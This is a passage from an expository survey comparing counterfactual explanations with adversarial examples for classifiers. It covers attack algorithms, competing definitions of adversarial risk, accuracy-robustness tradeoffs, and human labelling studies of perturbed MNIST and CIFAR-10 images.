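Carlini and Wagner's attack gets there by a different penalty. With two labels, their penalty is max(0, −2f(x')), which is positive while the applicant is still rejected and zero once she reaches the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues minimise

c · max(0, −2f(x')) + ‖δ‖₂²

While the penalty is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives δ = cw, which equals DeepFool's step when c = m/‖w‖₂² = 0.4. With a smaller c the applicant stops short of the boundary, and with a larger c she stops at it, because the penalty is zero there and going further would only add distance. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that succeeds, which is 0.4, so their method gives the same step as DeepFool.

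#### An error in the preprint

The preprint, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), reached the same conclusion by a faulty route. While simplifying the formula for the step, they lost a factor of 1/λ and got mλw/(λ + ‖w‖₂²). They then asked which λ would bring the score exactly to its target, and the answer was an "optimal" λ of

‖w‖₂² / (‖w‖₂² − 1)

For w = (3, 4), their optimal λ is 25/24. Putting this value into the correct formula gives a step of length 1.92 and a final score of −0.4, so the bank still rejects the applicant. They noticed that λ could be negative, which makes no sense for a weight on distance.

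The published version restores the missing factor and replaces the optimal value with the limit λ → 0. The equivalence still holds, but only in that limit. Both versions wrongly describe the search as increasing λ until the score reaches its target. λ increases in Wachter and colleagues' original formula, where it multiplies the penalty, but here it multiplies the distance and so must decrease.

### How far the equivalence extends

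With s = 0 and a positive λ, the explanation and DeepFool's result differ by

|f(x)| · λ / (‖w‖₂(λ + ‖w‖₂²))

In the example with λ = 1, the gap is 0.077. The gap is proportional to |f(x)|, so the two searches give closer results for applicants already near the boundary.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the gap between the explanation and each of the two attacks, but these bounds are much looser. If we read the matrix norm in their formulas in the usual way, both bounds come to 48 in this example (with c = 0.4 for Carlini and Wagner's attack), about 600 times the true gap. They are this loose because they allow for movement at right angles to w, although none of the searches moves in that direction. They also grow without limit as λ goes to zero, where the solutions coincide. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that no bound failed in their experiments, but with bounds this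 loose, that is weak evidence of similarity, and the exact formulas for the steps are better support.

The distance also depends on the target score. If an explanation uses a target of 5 to give the applicant some margin, she has to move a distance of 3 instead of 2. The attacks still stop at the boundary unless their target also includes a margin.

The result also depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended scaled L1, and in the example even plain L1 gives the step (0, 2.5), which neither attack takes under L2. Pawelczyk and colleagues used L2 throughout to make the comparison fair. That is reasonable for testing whether the methods share a structure, but it removes one of the main choices that explanation researchers made differently. The derivation also drops Carlini and Wagner's requirement that every value stay between 0 and 1. If the nearest boundary point lies outside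 that range, their attack has to return a different point.

The algebra doesn't cover attacks that look for the worst output within a fixed distance. With an L∞ limit of 2, projected gradient descent would take our applicant to the corner (2, 2), where her score is 4. This is a valid attack, but it isn't the smallest change under any of the distances in the table above. Freiesleben concludes from cases like this that methods for finding counterfactuals can also find adversarial examples, but some attack methods would produce poor explanations because they don't look for the nearest alternative.

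#### Searching among realistic inputs

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a closer match between two methods that search for realistic inputs: C-CHVAE, an explanation method that Pawelczyk had developed earlier with other colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues' attack, which produces "natural adversarial examples" (NAE). Both use a generative model, a network trained to produce inputs that resemble the data. An encoder turns the original input into a short code, and a decoder turns any code back into an input. Both methods look for the smallest change to the code that produces an input with a different label.

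C-CHVAE can also hold some features fixed, such as age. If it holds none fixed and the two methods share an encoder and a decoder, their objectives are identical for any classifier. This result covers more classifiers than the linear one. It also counts against the idea that attackers don't care about possible worlds, since here an attack and an explanation use the same device to stay realistic.

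The two methods can produce different outputs even when their objectives are identical, because both sample codes at random and there may be several good ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two results can't be farther apart than L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances that the methods searched in the space of codes and L limits how fast the decoder's output can change as the code changes. This bound is weak evidence that the results agree, because it holds even if the methods start from the same code and search in opposite directions.

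### How closely the methods agreed on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on three datasets that explanation researchers often use. Adult covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to decide whether to release each on bail. German Credit covers 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network, then searched for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. They allowed every feature to change.

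One of their measures is the rank correlation between the changes two methods make to the features. It is 1 if both methods rank the features in the same order by how much they change them, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the averages, where "C&W" is Carlini and Wagner's attack and "Wachter" is Wachter and colleagues' search.

| Data and model | Wachter and C&W | Wachter and DeepFool | Wachter and NAE | C-CHVAE and C&W | C-CHVAE and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE |
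|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Adult, logistic | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adult, network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| German, logistic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| German, network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

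In all six rows, Wachter and colleagues' search agrees better with C&W and DeepFool, which also follow the classifier's gradient, than with NAE. C-CHVAE uses a generative model and agrees best with NAE, the only attack that also uses one. Both explanation methods therefore agree more with the attacks that search as they do, which is what one would expect if purpose made no difference to the mathematics.

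Pawelczyk and colleagues' second measure is how often two methods arrive at nearly the same point. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and counted a match if the typical difference per feature was below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. Agreement was again highest between methods of the same family. They also drew 5,000 artificial points from two overlapping clouds and trained a logistic regression model to separate the clouds. In the examples they plotted, Wachter and colleagues' search and DeepFool found exactly the same points.

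The experiment's setup almost guaranteed the near-perfect correlations in the last column. Zhao and colleagues had used a different kind of generative model, but Pawelczyk and colleagues gave NAE the same encoder and decoder as C-CHVAE. The two programs then had the same objective and differed mainly in how they sampled codes.

The correlations for logistic regression are lower than the algebra predicts. The score is linear, so all three gradient-based searches should move along w and rank the features identically, giving a correlation of 1. The measured averages are between 0.88 and 0.95. Limits on the allowed values and imperfect optimisation probably explain the difference, but even in the simplest case the programs are only roughly equivalent.

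### What equal solutions leave open

These results rule out the common practice of calling a vector an adversarial example because an attack program produced it. If DeepFool and the search by Wachter and colleagues return the same applicant, she can't be an attack from one program and an explanation from the other, unless the words refer to what somebody does with the result. Freiesleben can agree, since he never claimed that the methods differ, and he says that attack methods generally don't guarantee a misclassified result.

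The results don't show that "counterfactual" and "adversarial example" mean the same thing. Suppose that the applicant who takes the step (1.2, 1.6) would repay her loan. By Freiesleben's definition, the new input is then a counterfactual and not an adversarial example. If she would default instead, the new input is adversarial, provided it is within ε. The derivation doesn't use the true label, so the searches return the same point in both cases. Anyone who concludes from this that the true label is irrelevant to the definition is already assuming that a definition may mention only what the searches use.

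The experiments have the same gap. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how close the outputs were to each other but did not check whether the new predictions were right, so some of the shared outputs may be good advice and others may be mistakes by the model.

Defining adversarial examples by DeepFool's formula implies that even Freiesleben's perfect classifier has them. This is consistent, but the term then no longer picks out failures of the classifier, which are mostly what security researchers want to count. Freiesleben's definition does pick out failures, but it requires labels that the search doesn't use and that may not exist.

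Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. The algebra doesn't settle this, because it doesn't determine whether the new prediction is right. The bank that counts pets would be tricking its own model if it advised the applicant with €6,000 to get another pet, but not if it advised her to save another €3,000.

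## Which label the new output is compared with

Whether the bank is tricking its own model depends on whether its new decision is wrong, and researchers check this in different ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by the label with which they compare f(x'):

| Test | An attack succeeds if | Label used for comparison |
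|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) | the old output |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ y(x) | the old true label |
| Error region | f(x') ≠ y(x') | the new true label |

The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The name "corrupted instance" comes from a different view of the task, in which somebody has changed x into x' and the classifier must recover the label of x from x' alone.

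Each test gives two measures of a classifier. *Risk* is the probability that an attack can succeed on a randomly drawn input if the attacker may move it by at most r. *Robustness* is the average distance the attacker has to move an input to succeed. For the error-region test, the formulas are

Risk(r) = Pr[some x' has d(x', x) ≤ r and f(x') ≠ y(x')]

Robustness = average over x of the smallest d(x', x) with f(x') ≠ y(x')

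The other two tests replace y(x'), one with f(x) and the other with y(x). At r = 0, prediction-change risk is zero and the other two risks equal the classifier's ordinary error rate.

Under prediction change, robustness is the average distance from an input to its counterfactual. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) also defines robustness for a chosen label, as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with that label. For an input that doesn't already have the label, this nearest input is the targeted counterfactual.

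### How the tests fit the earlier definitions

An input within ε of the original meets the prediction-change condition exactly when it is an ε-alternative. Freiesleben calls the error-region condition misclassification. His adversarial examples must meet both the prediction-change and error-region conditions, and his definitions don't use the corrupted-instance condition.

The error-region test alone is broader than his definition because it doesn't require the output to change. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly, and x' has a different true label but gets the same output. Then f(x') = f(x) = y(x) ≠ y(x'), so x' is in the error region although it is not an alternative. One example is the creditworthy applicant at (9, 0), whom the bank rejected just as it had rejected the original at (6, 1).

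Whether to leave out inputs whose correct label has changed is debatable. If an attacker adds strokes to a 3 until everyone reads an 8, and the postal service's classifier still reads a 3, the parcel goes to the wrong address and the attacker collects €5. But the attacker has only found an 8 that the classifier misreads, and the original 3 plays no part in the mistake.

Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stronger test, from work by Suggala and colleagues, in which the new output must differ from the true labels of both the original and the changed input. If the classifier gets the original right, this test is equivalent to Freiesleben's definition, because f(x) = y(x). In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) set a still stricter condition: the true label must stay the same and the new output must be wrong. This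 excludes the earlier example of a 3 changed so that people read it as an 8 and the classifier reads it as a 9.

### When the three tests agree

The three tests give the same verdict under two assumptions:

- Initial correctness: the classifier labels the original correctly, so f(x) = y(x).
- Truth proximity: a small change leaves the true label as it was, so y(x') = y(x) for every x' within the allowed distance.

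The proof is short. Together, the assumptions say that f(x), y(x) and y(x') are the same label. All three tests then compare f(x') with that label, so either all of them count x' as a success or none does. ∎

This holds for any number of labels. Diochnos and colleagues think both assumptions are reasonable when the altered images look the same to people and the classifier was right about the original image, but not in general. The table shows what can happen to an image of a 3 when one assumption fails.

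| People read the altered image as | Output before | Output after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | yes | no | no |

When people read the altered image as an 8, truth proximity has failed. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions still agree with each other, because the classifier was right about the original image, but both give the wrong result if we care about mistakes. Under either definition, the classifier fails if it correctly outputs 8 and succeeds if it keeps the original label.

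If the classifier misread the original as a 5, the initial-correctness condition fails. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions then give the same result, but the prediction-change definition still counts a change from the wrong label to the right one as an attack.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, avoid this second problem by requiring the original input to be classified correctly, so x' is an adversarial example only if f(x) = y(x) and f(x') ≠ y(x). They keep this definition even though they notice that it can count an unaltered image as adversarial. Suppose the classifier gets an ordinary image wrong but a close neighbour right. If we start from the neighbour, the ordinary image is a nearby input with the wrong output, so it meets the definition.

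### Rules that list bits

Diochnos and colleagues worked out how much the tests can differ for a simple family of classifiers. Each input is a string of bits, every bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the distance between two inputs is the number of bits that differ. Each classifier is a monotone conjunction, a rule that lists some of the bits and outputs yes only if every listed bit is 1.

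Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and a learning procedure has come up with a rule that lists 20.

Under prediction change, only the learned rule matters. When it says no, the attacker must switch on every listed bit that is 0, which is 10 bits on average. When it says yes, switching off one bit is enough, but this happens only once in 2²⁰ inputs. For a rule that lists k bits, the exact robustness is

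k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ

which is 10.000001 for k = 20.

Under the error-region test, the attacker never needs more than 5 changes. Switching on at most four bits makes yes the correct answer. If the learned rule then outputs no, it is already wrong. If it outputs yes, the attacker can make it wrong by switching off a bit that only the learned rule lists. By the paper's general theorem, error-region robustness is between one sixteenth of the shorter rule's length and that length plus one, so here it is between 0.25 and 5. If the learned rule's 20 bits include the true four, the exact average is 2.00002 changes, because about two of the four bits need switching on.

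The corrupted-instance test gives a result close to prediction change. Its theorem allows any value from 5 to 20.5, and the average is 9.5 when the 20 bits include the true four.

If the learning procedure finds the true rule instead, no input at any distance is misclassified, so error-region robustness is infinite.

| Average number of bits to change | Learned rule, 20 bits | True rule, 4 bits |
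|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 10 | 2.06 |
| Corrupted instance | 9.5 | 2.06 |
| Error region | 2 | infinite |

By two of the three tests, correcting all of the classifier's mistakes makes it much less robust.

Diochnos and colleagues found the same gap with rules that an algorithm had learned from data. Their algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that lists all 100 bits. For each training example whose correct answer is yes, it removes the bits that are 0 in that example. They gave it 7,232 random examples. A true rule with 20 or more bits outputs yes for fewer than one input in a million, so the examples almost never included a yes and the learned rule kept all 100 bits. It was still right on nearly all inputs, because both rules nearly always output no. Its robustness was about 50 bits under prediction change and corrupted instance, but under error region it was about half the length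 of the true rule, or about 10 bits for a 20-bit rule.

With a second algorithm, which never listed more than 8 bits, the three measures were almost equal for true rules of 20 bits or more. The large gap seems to occur only when the learned rule is much longer than the true one.

The example shows that nothing in the definitions forces the tests to agree, but it doesn't show that they disagree this much on images. Strings of random bits are very different from photographs, and this family of rules constantly violates truth proximity, since changing one bit can change the correct answer.

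### What each test has in its favour

Prediction change needs no true labels, so it applies even to inputs that have none. It also suits mathematical proof, because the proof only has to deal with f. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certified defences, which prove that no change within a given distance alters the output. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) points out that a network that always gives the same incorrect answer does perfectly on this test.

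The corrupted-instance test requires only the original input's label, which any test set supplies. Wang and colleagues use it to measure risk because labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable. The test also works when no function y determines the label from the input. For example, two loan applicants with identical forms may differ in whether they repay, and the test can still compare the output with what each did. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, mentions this advantage but also a serious drawback. As the allowed distance grows to cover the whole space, the classifier that does best on this test gives every input the same label.

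The error-region test is the only one of the three that always guarantees a mistake. The true rule has zero risk under it, and no other rule can do better. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) prefers it for this reason, since the corrupted-instance risk can be positive even for a classifier that is identical to the true rule. (Both works call the error-region version "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the allowed distance.)

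However, someone has to label the altered inputs for this test, and even unlimited ordinary data may not be enough to learn a classifier that does well on it. In one of Gourdeau's examples, the true rule uses either the first bit or the second, and these two bits are always equal in the data. Both candidate rules are therefore always right on unaltered data, so no number of examples can show which one is true. An attacker who changes one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so whatever rule we learn, its error-region risk is at least 1/2 for one of the two possible truths.

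According to *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), the corrupted-instance test suits problems where a wide gap separates the classes, and the error-region test suits problems where many inputs lie close to the boundary. Gourdeau illustrates the first kind of problem with boats and dogs, which look nothing alike, and the second with handwritten digits, some of which would become an 8 with a few strokes.

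The choice also affects proofs that every classifier is vulnerable. For inputs of 10,000 random bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that if a classifier is wrong 1% of the time, changing about 117 bits is enough to push half of all inputs into its error region. This result doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, which has no error region. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction change, which applies to any classifier that doesn't give almost all inputs the same label. That result can also apply to a perfect classifier, but it shows only that inputs with different labels lie fairly close together.

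### Whether accuracy conflicts with robustness

Many papers report that accurate classifiers tend to be less robust, or that making a classifier robust reduces its accuracy. For the rules that list bits, whether this is true depends entirely on the test. The table gives the risk when the attacker may change one bit. The 20-bit rule includes the four bits in the true rule, and the third classifier outputs "no" for every input.

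| Classifier | Accuracy | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, 4 bits | 100% | 31% | 31% | 0% |
| Learned rule, 20 bits | 94% | 0.002% | 6% | 31% |
| Always no | 94% | 0% | 6% | 31% |

The most accurate classifier is the least robust under prediction change and corrupted instance, but the most robust under error region. Gourdeau proves that, for every rule of this kind, a classifier that always answers no scores better than the true rule on the corrupted-instance test. The true rule changes its answer whenever the correct answer changes, which the test counts as an error.

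*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) describes a well-known example of the conflict with a different structure. Each input has one strong feature, which the attacker can't change, and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature matches the true label 90% of the time and the average of the weak ones matches it 99% of the time. The attacker shifts the weak features to look like those of the other class. A classifier that uses the average now agrees with the old label only 1% of the time, while one that uses the strong feature still agrees 90% of the time. By the corrupted-instance test, the more accurate classifier is much less robust.

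But suppose the shift has turned the input into a real member of the other class. Then the classifier that uses the average is still right 99% of the time after the attack, and the one that uses the strong feature is right only 10% of the time. Under the error-region test, there would be no conflict. Whether the conflict is real in this example therefore depends on whether the altered input keeps its true label, and the corrupted-instance test assumes that it does.

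Liu calls a change *relevant* if it alters the true label and *irrelevant* if it doesn't, and shows that either kind can produce a conflict. Small relevant changes that swap the classes can produce the most extreme case, in which accuracy under attack equals one minus ordinary accuracy. Irrelevant changes can also cause a conflict if they scramble a feature strongly tied to the true label, so the conflict is not always an artefact of the test.

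#### An equation that links the measures

Liu also gives an equation for a fixed change to each input. Let A be ordinary accuracy, A* the share of outputs that stay the same, and Ã the share of new outputs that match the old true label. Then

Ã = A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*)

A more accurate classifier also does better after the change if A* is above one half, but worse if A* is below one half. For example, at A* = 0.4, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers Ã from 44% to 42%.

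Liu states the equation for any number of labels, as long as the true labels and the outputs are each spread evenly over them. These conditions are too weak. The equation also assumes that every wrong output that changes becomes right, which is guaranteed only with two labels, and that right and wrong outputs are equally likely to change. For example, if a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong in each of two classes, and only those two outputs change, A and A* are both 0.75 and Ã is 1, but the equation gives 0.625 for Ã. The equation is better read as describing the special case in which errors and changes of output are unrelated.

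#### How much accuracy robustness has to cost

Even with the corrupted-instance test, the conflict may be small if the classifier is flexible enough. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, note that the earlier impossibility results of Tsipras and colleagues and of Nakkiran concern linear classifiers, and they instead allow any classifier with two labels. They compare the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attacks of size ε with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors without an attack. The two decision regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary may have corners.

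An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) for d features. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.01, that is 0.99, while √ε is 0.1. The constants still grow with the number of features, and the version for finite data would need at least about 10¹⁵ examples for ten features and ε = 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that the two labels become equally likely as inputs approach the boundary. This excludes problems like the bit rules, where every input has a definite label. It also means that inputs near the boundary have no single true label, so the error-region test cannot be applied to them even in principle.

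### What recent papers measure

Most of the recent work here compares the new output with the original input's true label. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) penalises a classifier whenever an attacker can move a point into the opposite class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that keep their original correct label under every change within ε. Nobody can try every change, so the paper runs AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A stronger attack might succeed where these fail, so the measured figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Liu defines all three tests but sets the error-region test aside, mainly because the true label of an altered input is usually unavailable, and warns that mixing up the definitions has led to claims that only seem to contradict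 each other.

Muthukumar and colleagues use one test to define an attack and another to measure robustness. By their definition, the true labelling function has no adversarial examples. But they compute robust accuracy by comparing each new output with the original input's true label, so the same function can score below 100%. They acknowledge that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness.

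One example is a photograph of a rose hip. Noise or blur can change some pixels by as much as 240/255 and leave it recognisable, but another change with the same L∞ size turns it into an image of something else. A classifier that keeps the rose hip label under all changes of that size must get the second image wrong. A smaller limit on the size of changes would exclude the harmful change, but also the harmless noise and blur.

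They fix this by replacing the distance with one that counts a change as large if it goes far in any direction from the image towards training images of other classes. Noise and blur then count as small changes, and changes that alter the true label count as large. To the extent that this works, truth proximity holds within the allowed set, and the three tests give the same result for images that the classifier gets right.

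## Whether a small change can alter the true label

Truth proximity can be tested for a given dataset and ε by checking whether people still give the changed inputs their original labels. Since 2018, several groups have run this test on images, which almost anyone can label.

What to call an altered image also depends on the answers. Suppose the classifier labeled the original correctly and the altered image lies within ε of the original.

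| People agree on | Classifier's output | Name |
|---|---|---|
| a label, old or new | changed, but not to that label | adversarial example |
| a new label | changed to that label | correctly classified alternative |
| a new label | unchanged | misclassified, but not an alternative |
| no label | any | input without an agreed true label |

### Hurried viewers

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise. Each person had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The researchers had altered some photographs, with ε = 32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so that ten networks would choose the other class.

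In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people did worse on the altered photographs than on the originals. Lower image quality doesn't explain all of this, because 22 of the 35 also did worse than they did when the same alteration was applied upside down. In a further test, people had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" with ε = 40. They chose the class that the attack aimed at more than half the time.

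Whether these people made mistakes depends on the true label of the altered photograph. Elsayed and colleagues assume that it is the label of the original, because their changes seemed too small to make a cat look like a dog to anyone with time to look. They offer little evidence for this. They invite readers to inspect the images, and they asked 13 participants by email about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. They also print an altered photograph of a cat, left out of the experiment, that looks rather like a dog even on long inspection. If they are right about the other photographs, the ones a network misclassified are adversarial examples, and the hurried viewers were wrong too.

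They suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which their networks lacked, might protect people who have time to look. Later work makes time look less important, at least for some changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, though even 800 milliseconds is only a glance. Changes designed with an ordinary network barely affected people, while changes designed with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images, affected them strongly.

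### Digits that turn into other digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change the true label without changing the classifier's output. For each MNIST digit they used, they looked for the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then altered the original towards it by a limited amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

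Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one.

| Alteration | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |

The successful L0 changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. So truth proximity fails for many digits at sizes of change that researchers had been using to measure robustness.

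Even a classifier with a mathematical guarantee can be wrong when a small change alters the true label. Zhang and colleagues proved that their network gives at least 87% of test digits the correct label under every L∞ change up to 0.4. The proof is sound, but it counts the original digit's label as correct even after the change. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the altered digits only 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 60%.) On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

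Tramèr and colleagues call an altered image an *invariance adversarial example* if its true label has changed to another valid label but the classifier's output has stayed the same. In Freiesleben's vocabulary, these images are misclassified but aren't alternatives, so they are not adversarial examples. At ε = 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered digits whose true label had changed. If the network also classified the originals correctly, the digits it agreed on are correctly classified alternatives for that network. The same image can therefore belong to different categories for different classifiers, even when nobody disputes its label.

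### Photographs that move between categories

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trouble with photographs once networks became robust enough to reveal it. Gaziv and colleagues later found that robust networks could be used to find small changes that alter people's answers. They showed 119 people photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds, with nine categories to choose from. They limited the L2 distance to 30, which allows a typical change of about 20/255 in each of the 150,528 numbers that make up an image. Two ordinary photographs in the collection are about 130 apart.

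At that limit, when the change was meant to make the image look like any other category, about 90% of answers were no longer the original animal. When it was meant to make the image look like one chosen category, about 60% of answers were that category, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had almost no effect.

If a network classifies an altered photo of a dog as a bird and people agree, the photo is a correctly classified alternative. People typically needed about twice as large a change as a robust network did before their answers shifted to the same extent. As the change grows, the photo could therefore become an adversarial example when only the network classifies it as a bird, then a correctly classified alternative when people do too.

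The 60% is an average over people and images, so we can't tell from it how many images reached that last stage. It could mean that 60% of the images convinced everyone or that viewers disagreed about every image. The experiment required only two viewers per image, and they had to pick an animal even if they saw a meaningless blur.

Whether a small change alters the true label also depends on what the label describes. When a photograph of a dog is changed so that everybody sees a bird, y changes if it describes the picture but not if it describes the animal photographed. The loan form raised the same problem, since one can judge either the numbers on it or the person who sent it. Elsayed and colleagues noticed this difficulty in 2018 and said that anyone hoping to fool people who aren't rushed would need a better source of truth than people's own labels.

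#### Robust networks are not a substitute for people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to use a robust network in place of human labellers, even though changes that influence its labels also influence people's. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust networks would confidently give it different labels. Sixty people then chose between those two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

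Each of the four networks agreed with people on about half of the pictures built against it, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be about 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always disagree and there are only two answers, so exactly one network matches the person's answer. The finding is that no network did noticeably better than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

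These pictures have no original, so there is no distance to measure and they can't be alternatives. Where people agree on one of the two labels, the network that gave the other label has misclassified the picture.

### How often a standard attack changes the label

A common test of robustness attacks the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and counts how many the network still gives their original label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that scored 73.71%, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked photographs that the network got wrong and rated their confidence as high or low.

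On average, the three people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked photographs than on the originals. The researchers called an attacked photograph valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 attacked photographs were invalid.

| Group | Photographs | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | adversarial example, if the network was right before the attack |
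| Most people and the network choose the same new label | about 280 | correctly classified alternative |
| Other invalid photographs | about 440 | input without an agreed true label |

The condition in the first row matters because some of the 1,902 are presumably ordinary mistakes. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 93.68%, so it had got about 630 of the 2,629 wrong before any attack.

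Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on this benchmark, assuming they correctly label every photograph that the network does. They found the same limit by extrapolating from many training runs to unlimited computing power and perfect training data. They therefore propose dropping the invalid photographs, which raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This is better than marking a classifier wrong for giving the same label as every human viewer. But an attack on a different network would alter each photograph differently, so a list of invalid photographs made by attacking one network may not apply to another.

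The rule for validity is also lenient. The published scores imply that the average person still mislabelled about one in six of the 1,902 "valid" photographs. The count of 727 is a rough estimate because only three people took part, all from the team that trained the network.

This result confirms what Tramèr and colleagues expected for photographs, with a much smaller ε than they needed for digits. Later definitions of an attack, from 2025, exclude photographs whose true label has changed.

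### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

Some much larger changes do not alter the true label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with conspicuous geometric patterns, choosing among ten classes without a time limit. They saw 25 photographs at each level of difficulty and averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level. The patterns had been very effective at making some networks misclassify photographs. A patterned photograph that a network now misclassifies keeps its true label, so it is an adversarial example if ε is large enough to include it, but only a misclassified alternative with the usual small ε.

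*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied large changes that turn a picture into coloured noise while the network's output stays the same, with near-total confidence. Five people labelled altered CIFAR-10 photographs and were allowed to answer "cannot tell".

| L2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gave the original label | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
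| People answered "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| Network gave the original label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each altered column is based on only 12 to 23 answers, but the fall is too steep to be chance. The network gives confident answers to the pictures at the right of the table, even though they have no agreed true label. Despite the title, these pictures aren't adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense, because the network's output hasn't changed and there is no true label for it to get wrong. They aren't invariance adversarial examples either, since that definition requires a new valid label.

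In the two CIFAR-10 studies, the larger change reduced people's accuracy less. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the L∞ limit of 8/255 in the attack on the robust network allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74. That attack lowered people's accuracy by 25 points, whereas Borji's participants recognised photographs altered by a distance of 2.5 as well as unaltered ones. This is presumably because Borji's changes were designed to preserve the network's answer, while the attack was designed to change it. The comparison is loose, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at photographs that had fooled their network.

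Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that fully avoids this problem is as hard as the original classification task. Such a distance would always place two inputs with the same true label nearer to each other than to any input with a different label. We could then keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. That would already be a perfect classifier, so we would have no need of ε.

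When the distance is imperfect, any choice of ε either allows some changes that alter the true label or excludes some that don't, as with the rose hip. In the paper's example, two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch both have an L2 size of 19, but one replaces the bird with a pineapple and the other adds random noise too faint to see.

#### Noticing a change is a different matter

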